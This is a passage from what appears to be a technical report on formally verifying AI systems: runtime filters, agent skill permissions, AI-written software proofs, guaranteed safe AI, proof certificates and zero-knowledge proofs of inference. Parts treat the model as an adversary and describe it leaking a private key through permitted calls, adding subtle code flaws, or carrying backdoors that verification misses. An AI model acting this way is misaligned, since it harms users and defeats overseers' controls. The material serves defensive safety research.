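Verification researchers often reply to such results that worst-case hardness concerns arbitrary systems, while a developer can choose which system to build. This choice completely removes the obstacle posed by Rice's theorem, since the developer can build a network that always stops. It also helps against backdoors, because a buyer can ask the contractor for a proof of robustness, and no valid proof exists for a network that isn't robust.

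For NP-completeness, the reply works for some properties but not others. For example, Ladner and colleagues note that specialised algorithms can quickly verify the competition's two-level lattice networks. Such a network divides a set of linear functions into groups, takes the minimum within each group, and returns the largest of these minimums. To prove that the output never exceeds 5, a verifier only has to show, for each group, that no allowed input makes all of the group's functions exceed 5. This requires solving one linear problem per group, and the largest lattice networks in the competition have 64 groups.

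Proving that the output never falls below some number can be much harder if there are many inputs. Each group can stand for a clause of a Boolean formula, with the function 1 − a for "A" and a for "not A". The output is then below ½ at some input exactly if every clause contains a function that is below ½ there, which is possible exactly if the formula can be true. Deciding whether the output can fall below ½ is therefore as hard as solving NP-complete problems, even though the same design is easy to verify for a different question.

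Training for provability is a weaker remedy than a special design, since it only pushes the weights toward values that are easier to verify. It also reduces accuracy and can still leave properties neither proved nor disproved, as the certified image classifiers showed. Other restrictions can remove abilities that developers want. Agarwal and colleagues argue that capping how fast a transformer's output can change would prevent the sharp attention it needs to carry out algorithms, and that the resulting guarantees would be weak anyway.

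Proving that a general-purpose language model never gives a particular answer can be as hard as proving that a Boolean formula can never be true, and no training method can remove this difficulty. Suppose a model can reliably check whether a given assignment makes a formula true. A developer puts a formula in the prompt, lets the user supply the assignment, and wants to prove that the model never answers "true". This holds exactly if the formula can never be true, so a proof about the model would also settle the formula. The difficulty comes from what the model can do, so it would remain even if every weight were easy to understand. The developer can avoid it only by limiting the model's abilities or by proving something that doesn't depend on whether the formula can be true. For example, the developer could prove that the surrounding software never carries out a command without a person's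 approval, whatever text the model produces.

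## Can a guarantee cover the whole system and its effects in the world?

Developers can prove what the software around a model will allow, even when they cannot prove what the model will do. Such proofs work for a model of any size, and they take much less work now that AI can write them. Guarantees about the physical world are harder because they also need a mathematical description of that world. Engineers have good descriptions of some machines, but nobody has one that predicts what people will do with a chatbot's advice or how a new virus will affect people.

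### Guarding a model that nobody can predict

The strategy is to assume the model may produce any output, and to prove that the surrounding software still keeps the system safe. The proof doesn't use the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on the network's size or design.

Suppose a network drives a car towards a wall. Ten times a second it chooses an acceleration of at most 2 m/s². The brakes can slow the car by 8 m/s², so at speed v it needs v²/16 metres to stop. A runtime filter, which is a small program between the network and the engine, does the following:

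1. Read the speed and the distance to the wall.
2. Calculate the speed and distance a tenth of a second from now if the car carries out the network's command.
3. If the car could still stop in time from there, carry out the command.
4. Otherwise, ignore the command and brake as hard as possible.

At 20 m/s the car needs 25 metres to stop. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second brings it 2.01 metres closer to the wall and raises its speed to 20.2 m/s, from which it needs 25.5 metres to stop. The filter therefore allows this command only if the wall is at least about 27.5 metres away. If the car can stop in time now, it can still do so after any command that passes step 3 or after the filter brakes. This proves that a car that starts far enough away never hits the wall, even if the network always chooses the worst possible command.

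The proof depends on the fallback braking in step 4. If the road is icy and the brakes manage only 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and the filter reacts far too late. In their self-driving car example, Dalrymple and colleagues address this problem by adding monitors that check during the drive whether the proof's assumptions still hold. If an assumption fails, a backup system takes over. This system has a smaller specification, such as avoiding collisions without necessarily reaching the destination, and its proof makes weaker assumptions about the road.

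The monitor has to detect the ice early enough for the backup to work. A filter that always assumed ice would avoid this problem. Weaker assumptions like this make the guarantee more dependable, but they also make the car less useful, because the filter would forbid the same acceleration anywhere within 104 metres of the wall.

For an AI agent, the commands are tool calls, such as opening a file or sending a message, and the fallback is usually to refuse or to ask a person. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the strategy to skills, which are add-on packages for agents. A skill contains written instructions, often scripts, and a manifest that lists the permissions it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. The aim is to prove that nothing outside the manifest can happen when an agent uses the skill.

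Metere does not try to verify the language model, and treats it as an adversary that may request anything. The method makes one assumption about the runtime, the program that operates the agent, which is that it can intercept every tool call before the call takes effect. If D is the set of declared permissions, the property is

for every action e in a session, the permission that e requires is in D.

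The method has three layers.

1. An analyser reads each script without running it and computes a set that includes every effect the script could have. As with interval bounds for a network, it replaces exact values with summaries, such as a pattern that covers many file names. If the set lies within D, the script passes. If the analyser cannot tell what a command will do, it has to assume that the command could do anything.
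2. A type checker examines each tool call from the model and rejects it if the permission it requires is not in D.
3. A solver searches for a sequence of calls after which the actions that took place differ from the approved actions in the log. With ten declared permissions, one symbol for everything else and sequences of eight calls, there are 11⁸ cases, or about 214 million, which a computer can check exhaustively.

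The evidence is packaged with the skill, and the runtime checks it again at startup, so users don't have to trust the skill's author. They still have to trust the checking software, for which Metere provides 53 unit tests. The runtime requires a person to approve every irreversible action of an unverified skill, and requires approval less often when the skill has stronger evidence.

The first layer needs an analyser that never misses an effect. Metere suggests existing tools such as Semgrep and CodeQL, but developers mainly use these to find bugs, and they can miss some. Metere's definition also counts requests that the runtime refuses. A model that may request anything can request something undeclared, so no proof could satisfy the literal definition. A proof could still guarantee that the system never carries out an undeclared action.

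That guarantee still allows a great deal of harm. Suppose a skill is permitted to read files and connect to the internet because it looks up references for a document. The model could read a private key and send it to an attacker, and both actions would be within D. Metere calculates that a model can leak at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits through each call, which is about 3.5 bits with ten permissions. But this figure counts only the choice of permission, and a single permitted internet request can contain an entire file.

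Narrower permissions help because if the manifest allows connections to only one address, the attacker has to control that address. But an agent allowed to write to customers can still mislead them, and an agent allowed to edit a program can still add a subtle flaw. To rule these out, the manifest would need a formula that identifies misleading messages and harmful edits, and nobody has one.

### The cost of proving software correct

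A filter can't be relied on if its code is wrong, and until recently, verifying even a small program was a major project. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls memory and hardware). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for a kernel of 8,700 lines, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

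Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to change this. They are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little damage. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again, so nobody has to read the failed attempts. Only the checker, a small program, has to be correct.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company. They started from fuzz tests that Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had for these libraries. A fuzz test feeds a program many partly random inputs and checks for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes an input to the library.

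EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how each test became a theorem that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The project took a few weeks.

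The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needs around 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of allotted memory) in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

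The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the reduction in work, because the seL4 proof establishes much more. It shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, while a library could satisfy the no-crash property even if it ignored its input and always returned the wrong answer. OpenNET mentions one result closer to seL4's, a proof that the Linux kernel's code for a compressed data format follows the published standard. Even so, going from decades of expert work on one kernel to a few weeks for 123 libraries is a very large change.

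A proof about a compiled program also avoids relying on the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. A proof about source code holds for the running program only if that translation is correct. Working with machine instructions also means that the same model of the processor can be used for every programming language. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers and servers. Zellic, a security company, believes it is the first published proof of this kind. Its team used frontier models guided by human experts.

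### What the checker does not check

EconoTimes reports that the no-crash theorems assume a single-threaded program on a model of Linux and of RISC-V, an instruction set that is simpler and much less common than x86. They also assume a fixed amount of memory. Functions that the entry points never call can still contain bugs, and so can programs that do several things at once. Proofs can cover concurrent programs, though. Researchers have verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, on a model with eight processors that may interleave their steps in any order. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the theorem covers only the repaired library, so it doesn't protect anyone still running the old one.

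In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) calls the amount that users have to trust "still huge", because an error in the description of the processor or of Linux could invalidate every proof that relies on it. He wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Researchers' reputations used to give some assurance that a proof was about something worthwhile. Other experts also reviewed projects like seL4 for years, and still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than such reviewers can examine.

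Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the objection more precise in *The proof is in the spec*. A proof checker confirms only that a theorem follows from certain definitions, not that the model and the specification are right. If an AI writes the model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, either can be wrong without any error message. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

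One of their examples comes from a test of programs that translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements. The researchers supplied a deliberately false step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The translator declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true when A is never true. The false step therefore became provable, and a checker would accept the proof.

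Descriptions of real systems go wrong in a similar way. Researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a widely used database, implements Raft, a procedure that keeps copies of data in agreement. Claude essentially returned the description from the original Raft paper. This description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd. Across frontier models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

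This objection is weaker for the 123 libraries than for most AI-written proofs. The theorem is about the compiled program itself, so no AI had to describe the program, and the existing fuzz tests largely determined what to prove. The project could grow so quickly partly because "does not crash" means the same thing for every library. Specifying what each library should compute would have taken separate work for each one.

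### When a network steers a machine

The car filter worked because the wall stood still and a single formula gave the stopping distance. Engineers may also want a guarantee for a network that controls a drone or a chemical plant without a simple filter. The network's output changes the physical system, and the system's new state becomes the network's next input. Verification researchers call this a closed loop. Proving something about each output separately isn't enough, because small deviations can build up from one step to the next.

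Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could be in:

1. Start with the set of possible initial states.
2. Use bound propagation to find limits for the network's output on that set.
3. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state the system could pass through before the network acts again.
4. Check that none of these states is unsafe, then return to step 2 with the states in which the system could now be.

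Step 3 has to include the time between the network's decisions, because a drone that is clear of a wall at every tenth of a second may still hit it in between.

As with networks alone, loose bounds are the main difficulty, and the loop makes them worse. Suppose a cart is x metres from its target, and once a second a network reads x and outputs

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x),

which always equals −x. During the next second, the cart moves by u/2, so its distance from the target halves. If it starts between 0.8 and 1.2 metres away, it is between 0.4 and 0.6 metres away one second later. Interval arithmetic puts u between −1.2 and −0.8 and treats it as unrelated to x, so it puts the new distance between 0.2 and 0.8. The computed range has grown by half while the true range has shrunk by half. After ten seconds the true range is less than half a millimetre wide, and the computed range is 23 metres wide.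 A useful tool therefore has to record how u depends on x, for example with the linear bounds or zonotopes that verifiers use inside networks.

The calculation above covers a fixed number of steps. To prove that a property holds forever, a tool can look for a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. Any cart within 1.2 metres of the target is within 0.6 metres a second later, so it stays within 1.2 metres forever.

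*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition for tools of this kind. In 2026 four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, competed on 12 benchmarks. The systems were either continuous, with a state that changes smoothly, or hybrid, which also switch between modes, as a walking robot does when its foot touches the ground. The networks included feedforward controllers, which have no loops of their own. The main competition for verifying networks alone drew 13 tools. Fewer groups work on closed loops, although that is where a network's mistakes have physical consequences.

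### Guaranteed safe AI

Every closed-loop proof relies on equations for the machine and its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend this approach to advanced AI in general, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Their 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and several specialists in verification. A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI itself:

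- a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of the world model;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a quantitative bound showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The specification differs from a goal to maximise because a system can satisfy it completely and then has nothing further to optimise. The guarantee can be a sound upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance. Society would decide what limit is acceptable, as it does for nuclear power plants and aircraft.

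Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked as intended:

| Component | Lowest grade | Some grades in between | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited. 4: models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | No model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
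| Specification (0–7) | None | 2: rules in ordinary language, which an AI interprets. 3: hand-written formulas for limited properties. 6: hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | A complete account of everything people might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 1–5: increasingly thorough tests. 8: a search with a known limit on what it has not yet covered. 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

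Only verifier grades 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Grades can differ within one system, so a developer might use a very strong model of the sensors and a weaker one of the people nearby. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing what a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold in every case. For a pedestrian, the list might contain every path they could take at up to running speed. This avoids having to predict people, but a longer list leaves the system fewer actions it may take.

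The proposal allows for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system acts ten times a second, the guaranteed probability is 96% for an hour but only 42% for a day. Guarantees over long periods therefore need an extremely reliable model, and somebody has to justify the value of ε, presumably with measurements.

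Dalrymple and colleagues also build on *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), in which Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose to extend proofs down to the hardware. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips, which the proofs did not cover. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with simple devices, such as sensors and memory, and combine them into larger systems. Each device would have a proof based on physics and a way to reveal tampering. They suggest early products such as AI chips that provably work only in a certain place or until a certain date, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

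The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme's original plan was to build world models and proofs for particular uses, such as balancing an electricity grid, and to let an AI act only within the limits the proofs establish.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

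Critics object that proofs are about symbols, not the world. The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, illustrates their point. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof about the parachute, the wind or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk. Chip designers, who have used formal verification for decades, also tend to prove individual parts correct and test the complete chip by simulation.

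Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing, which assumes that future conditions will resemble the tests, but it doesn't justify the word "guaranteed". They draw a comparison with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this with models and safety margins, without proving that any particular bridge would stand. If advanced AI could match that record, it would be a great success, but the judgment that a system is safe would still be a well-founded estimate.

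Another objection is that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. To predict exactly how a new virus affects people, one would have to simulate the virus and a human body over a long period. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of a minimal cell, which is far simpler than a human cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation seems even harder to model, because its effects depend on who reads it, where they repeat it and what they already believe.

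Even a perfect model would need data about the present state of the world, and critics consider these data out of reach too. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a piece of human brain about a millionth the size of the whole. The work produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and the map still needed correction by hand. In many systems, small errors in the starting data also grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, predicting a quantity to within 1% after 30 days requires knowing it today to about one part in a hundred billion.

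These two objections apply to exact prediction, but a proof may need only cautious limits. The car filter uses an upper limit on speed and a lower limit on braking, both easy to measure, instead of predicting where the car will be in ten seconds. Cautious limits work well when most safe actions are clearly safe. They don't work for the virus, because biologists cannot give a useful upper limit on the harm from an unfamiliar sequence, and a verifier using worst-case assumptions would reject nearly everything.

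Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could be seriously dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate world models must then be possible. But people might not be able to use such a model for a proof, because a verifier has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. The AI's knowledge may also be spread through its weights in a form that nobody can audit (grade 1 in the table).

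Defenders of the proposal reply that critics are attacking broader claims than the proposal makes. A DNA synthesiser, for example, can compare each order with a list of known pathogens, and proving that it never makes anything on the list doesn't require simulating a human body. The reply is fair for the early products, and such a machine would be worth having, though buyers would still need to know that the proof describes the machine they received.

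The reply doesn't cover the whole proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues give the detailed example of a system that checks whether the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a set limit. Its world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and critics say nobody can build such a model. Another example is an AI that designs climate interventions and verifies that they won't damage ecosystems. The criticism seems right about these ambitious examples and wrong about the list of known pathogens. However, a list doesn't stop someone who designs a new pathogen, and that possibility is a main reason to worry about advanced AI in biology.

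The last objection is that AI will help too late. Experts have spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without coming close to the necessary models. On this view, AI at the level of human experts would only add more experts, so building the models would require superintelligence, and by then the danger would already have arrived.

The proofs of 2026 show that AI far short of that can transform proof writing. Dalrymple and colleagues had thought they might be able to automate much of this work safely, for example with a system trained only on mathematics and computer science, which would know little about the outside world. Instead, a general-purpose model wrote the proofs for the 123 libraries. This weakens the critics' claim that more expert labour makes little difference, since proofs like seL4's had been so rare because expert labour was scarce. It doesn't refute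 the critics, who had already granted that AI would probably help with proofs.

Their doubts about modelling have held up better. AI systems' descriptions of existing software matched the code less than half the time, even though all the code was available. The theorems about the libraries needed models of a processor and an operating system, which people designed and documented. They did not need a model of a patient or a crowd. Producing proofs cheaply also depends on fast, reliable feedback. A proof checker can reject a million bad proofs without harming anyone, but an error in a model of a virus may show up only after months of experiments, or when people fall ill.

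## How can an outsider trust a verification result?

When a company reports that a verifier has proved something about its model, an outsider may doubt that the proof is correct, or that it is about the same model the outsider is using. Small programs that check other programs' proofs help with the first doubt. Cryptography can now settle much of the second, even when the model's weights are secret.

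### What has to be right

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. For a neural network it usually includes:

- the specification;
- the file that describes the network, and the program that produced this file from the trained weights;
- the verifier, along with any solvers and libraries it calls;
- the assumption that the network calculates with exact numbers;
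- the software and chips that later run the network.

The verifier is a large part of what an outsider must trust. In a talk on *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer said that verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code and that bugs in them are inevitable. They also pointed out that when a verifier finds a property false, it supplies a counterexample that anyone can try on the network, but when it finds a property true, it usually supplies no evidence.

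Duong and colleagues note that past verification competitions exposed errors in several tools, including reported proofs of properties that had counterexamples. Other false proofs may have gone unnoticed because the organisers seldom know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, Ladner and colleagues require the second tool to produce a valid counterexample. If no tool produces one, a reported proof earns full points even if it is wrong.

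### Proofs about exact numbers

A verifier's proof can also be mathematically correct but fail to hold for the running program. Most verifiers reason about real numbers, while computers round. Suppose one node of a network adds 16,777,216, then 1, then −16,777,216. The exact sum is 1. In the common 32-bit format the result is 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it down to 16,777,216. If the computer adds the two large numbers first, it gets 1. A verifier could therefore correctly prove that the node always outputs 1 in exact arithmetic, even though the network in use could output 0.

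Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but small rounding errors arise in every layer. The order of the additions can vary between chips, or even with the number of requests a chip handles at once. Attackers have exploited these errors to find inputs that fool networks a verifier had proved robust. One remedy is to widen every bound enough to cover the worst possible rounding. Another is to prove the property with a margin, but this helps only if somebody also shows that the rounding errors stay within that margin.

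Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge, which led Ladner and colleagues to change their competition rules in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance. For example, a network that returns its input unchanged, with inputs between 0 and 1, satisfies the property that its output never exceeds 1. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit the input 1.0001 as a counterexample, and the answers "the property holds" and "the property is violated" could both count as correct.

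Under the new rules, the submitted input must lie exactly within the allowed region. The organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and can be used to penalise any tool that reported a proof. If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that submitted the input still gets its points, but the other tools lose none. The organisers describe the rule as a compromise because ONNX Runtime also rounds. Borderline verdicts are repeatable, but they may differ from what exact arithmetic would give.

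### Questions with known answers

An examiner can catch a verifier's false proofs by testing it on problems whose answers are already known. The competition's networks built from Boolean formulas serve this purpose, but they look nothing like a trained classifier. SoundnessBench provides more ordinary networks. It trains each network to get a chosen allowed input wrong. During the same training, it runs attacks to find other inputs that the network gets wrong and trains the network to get those right. The finished network has a known counterexample that the usual attacks tend to miss, so any verifier that reports a proof for it has made a mistake.

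SoundnessBench exposed bugs in several leading verifiers. Failing the benchmark shows that a verifier has a bug, but passing is much weaker evidence that it has none, because a test can miss bugs. A developer who wants to rely on a particular proof needs evidence about that proof.

### Proof certificates

A proof certificate is a record of a proof that a small separate program can check. The user then has to trust the checker but not the verifier. The small network used earlier to explain branch and bound, with output

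y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and inputs between 0 and 1, shows what a certificate contains. To prove y ≥ −0.25, the verifier has to rule out y < −0.25, and its certificate could read as follows.

1. Split into the cases x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. The checker confirms that these cover every input.
2. In the first case, multiply x₂ ≥ 0 by 2. Here y equals 2x₂, so the result is y ≥ 0, which contradicts y < −0.25.
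3. In the second case, add x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. Here y equals x₁ + x₂, so the result is again y ≥ 0.

The checker only has to multiply, add and compare. The verifier may have spent hours finding the right split and multipliers, but the check doesn't depend on how it found them. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates of this type to Marabou. If rounding has made the verifier find a contradiction that doesn't exist, the check fails at that case and the user gets a warning. The checker needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. A later version of the checker avoids rounding altogether, and its developers proved the mathematical results it relies on.

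Certificates can become very large. Even the small example needs an extra entry to show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative and that the first ReLU therefore passes it on unchanged. A verifier derives huge numbers of such facts and often records them all, including those the final proof doesn't use. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary entries, reducing the size of certificates by 37% to 82% on average and the checking time by 30% to 88%. Recording a proof also slows the verifier down. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), it takes up memory and requires switching off some of the verifier's shortcuts, because the certificate format cannot express them. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues point out in *Picid* (2025) that only a handful of verifiers produce certificates, each in its own format.

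Duong and colleagues designed a common format that leaves most of this out. Their certificate lists only the cases into which the verifier split the problem. Their checker, which has about 800 lines of code, confirms that the list is complete, then uses the solver Gurobi to confirm that each case contains no counterexample. They adapted α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to write these certificates.

The evaluation used 400 true robustness properties of 16 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for finding, recording and checking each proof. NeuralSAT with the new checker completed 363, compared with 70 for Marabou with its own checker. The largest network had 1.7 million parameters, so certificates are feasible for networks of about the size that verifiers handle well.

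However, the trusted base includes Gurobi as well as the 800 lines. The cases in NeuralSAT's certificates left an average of about 600 ReLUs undecided, so Gurobi has to finish a good part of the search, and it is a large program that rounds its numbers. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against errors in any one of them. Marabou's certificates take more work to produce but leave much less to trust, which seems worth the extra time for a result that matters.

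No format is likely to provide short certificates for every true property of a ReLU network. When a property is false, a counterexample serves as a short certificate. If every true property had a short certificate too, NP would equal coNP, meaning that every problem with short proofs for its "yes" answers would also have short proofs for its "no" answers. Most complexity theorists doubt this.

### Is it the same model?

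Even a perfectly checked certificate applies only to one particular file of weights. Dalrymple and colleagues expect people to be able to check the proofs behind guaranteed safe AI with very little trust in anyone, as they can with mathematical proofs. Critics reply that nobody can tell from a proof which machine it describes.

Suppose a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it cannot make harmful sequences. To trust it, the buyer would have to confirm that every wire and transistor matches the proof, and that the machine has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. This would require the full designs and probably taking the machine apart, and even then a complete check may be impossible. An inspector with that much access could also learn how to attack the machine. A chatbot is even harder to check, because its users never see the machine and cannot know whether the proof they received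 matches the system they are using. The critics conclude that such guarantees would need intensive and continuous physical inspection, covering the hardware, source code, development tools and designs. They doubt that the leading AI companies would agree to it.

The objection holds for the synthesiser. It was reasonable for the chatbot when the critics made it, but a provider can now show which weights produced a reply without letting anyone inspect the weights.

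### How a provider proves which weights it used

The method uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that shows someone carried out a computation correctly and reveals nothing else. The method has four steps.

1. The provider feeds its weights w into a cryptographic function and publishes the result, a short fingerprint c called a commitment. Nobody can work out w from c, and the provider cannot feasibly find other weights that fit the same c.
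2. A user sends a prompt x, and the provider runs the model and returns a reply y.
3. The provider produces a proof of the statement "I know weights that match c and that give y on x".
4. The user's computer checks the proof against c, x and y. It doesn't need the weights and doesn't run the model.

It may seem impossible to check a calculation without repeating it, but random spot checks can do this. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider reports that

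(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 51),

where semicolons separate the rows. The last entry should be 50. A checker picks random numbers, say 1 and 10, and multiplies both sides by them. On the left, the second table turns (1, 10) into (65, 87), and the first turns that into (239, 543). On the right, the reported table gives (239, 553). The results differ, so the report is wrong. For tables with 5,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes 125 billion small multiplications, and this check takes 75 million. A wrong table passes only if the random numbers happen to hide the error, which is extremely unlikely if the checker picks them from a large enough range.

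Zero-knowledge proofs use more elaborate checks because the user must not see the tables. The provider first commits to all the intermediate values. It then derives the "random" numbers by running those commitments through a hash function, which scrambles them in a way nobody can control, so the provider cannot adjust the values to suit the check.

### FlashProve

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At its usual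 rate, FlashProve takes about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) report these main costs. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU for data centres.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving 24 requests together | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
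| Proving one request alone | About 17 tokens a second |
| Size of the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | About 19 MB |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | 70 to 95 times as much |

Part of the speed comes from the model's design. Maverick is a mixture of experts that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, and the proof has to cover only those. FlashProve also runs after the model has replied, when every token is known, so it can process the tokens together instead of one after another.

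Proving a reply takes 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time, so few providers would prove every reply, but they may not have to. If users could demand proofs for randomly chosen replies after receiving them, a provider that swapped in a cheaper model for 1% of its replies would have about a 95% chance of being caught within 300 demands. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add less than a tenth to the provider's GPU time. Someone who depends on a particular reply would still need a proof for it.

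Length is a tighter limit, because the prompt and reply together can have at most 1,024 tokens. This rules out long documents, most work by agents, and the long written reasoning that today's best models produce before answering. The start-up Attestable announced a system in August 2026 that handles about 16,000 tokens, though noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its speed figures as alpha results. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress" and that there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

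FlashProve has a trusted base of its own. Anthropic's model Claude helped build it, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main security properties in the proof assistant Lean. These include soundness, which here means that a provider cannot get a false statement accepted. One proof checker, written in Lean, is slow but provably accepts only what the soundness theorem allows. A faster C++ checker, intended for everyday use, agreed with it on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the running code, so a person has to compare them. The program that produces the proofs is not formally verified. A bug there shouldn't let a false proof past a sound checker, but it might leak information about the weights, so the provider bears most of that risk.

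A valid proof shows that a reply came from the committed model, but not that the reply is accurate or safe. If the model invents a source or explains how to make a poison, the proof is still valid. A model with a planted backdoor also passes verification, because the backdoor is part of the committed weights.

### Proving a test score for secret weights

Zero-knowledge proofs can also support claims about capabilities. Outsiders usually have to take a developer's benchmark scores on trust, because they cannot see which model was tested. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed combining zero-knowledge proofs of a model's outputs on a whole dataset into a certificate that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated score. If the developer later proves that a reply came from weights matching the same cryptographic commitment, the user knows that the tested model produced it.

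At FlashProve's speed, a test of 1,000 questions with 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours to prove on one H100. The proofs would fill 19 GB, and checking them one after another would take nearly five hours. This is practical for a short question-and-answer test, but METR's software tasks, which can require an agent to work for hours, are far too long. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois on how quickly this overhead has fallen over the past two years, and describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

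A proved score can still mislead. The developer may have trained the model on the answers. An evaluator can prevent this by revealing new questions only after the developer publishes its commitment. The developer might also rerun the test with different random numbers for sampling and keep the best result, unless the evaluator supplies those numbers.

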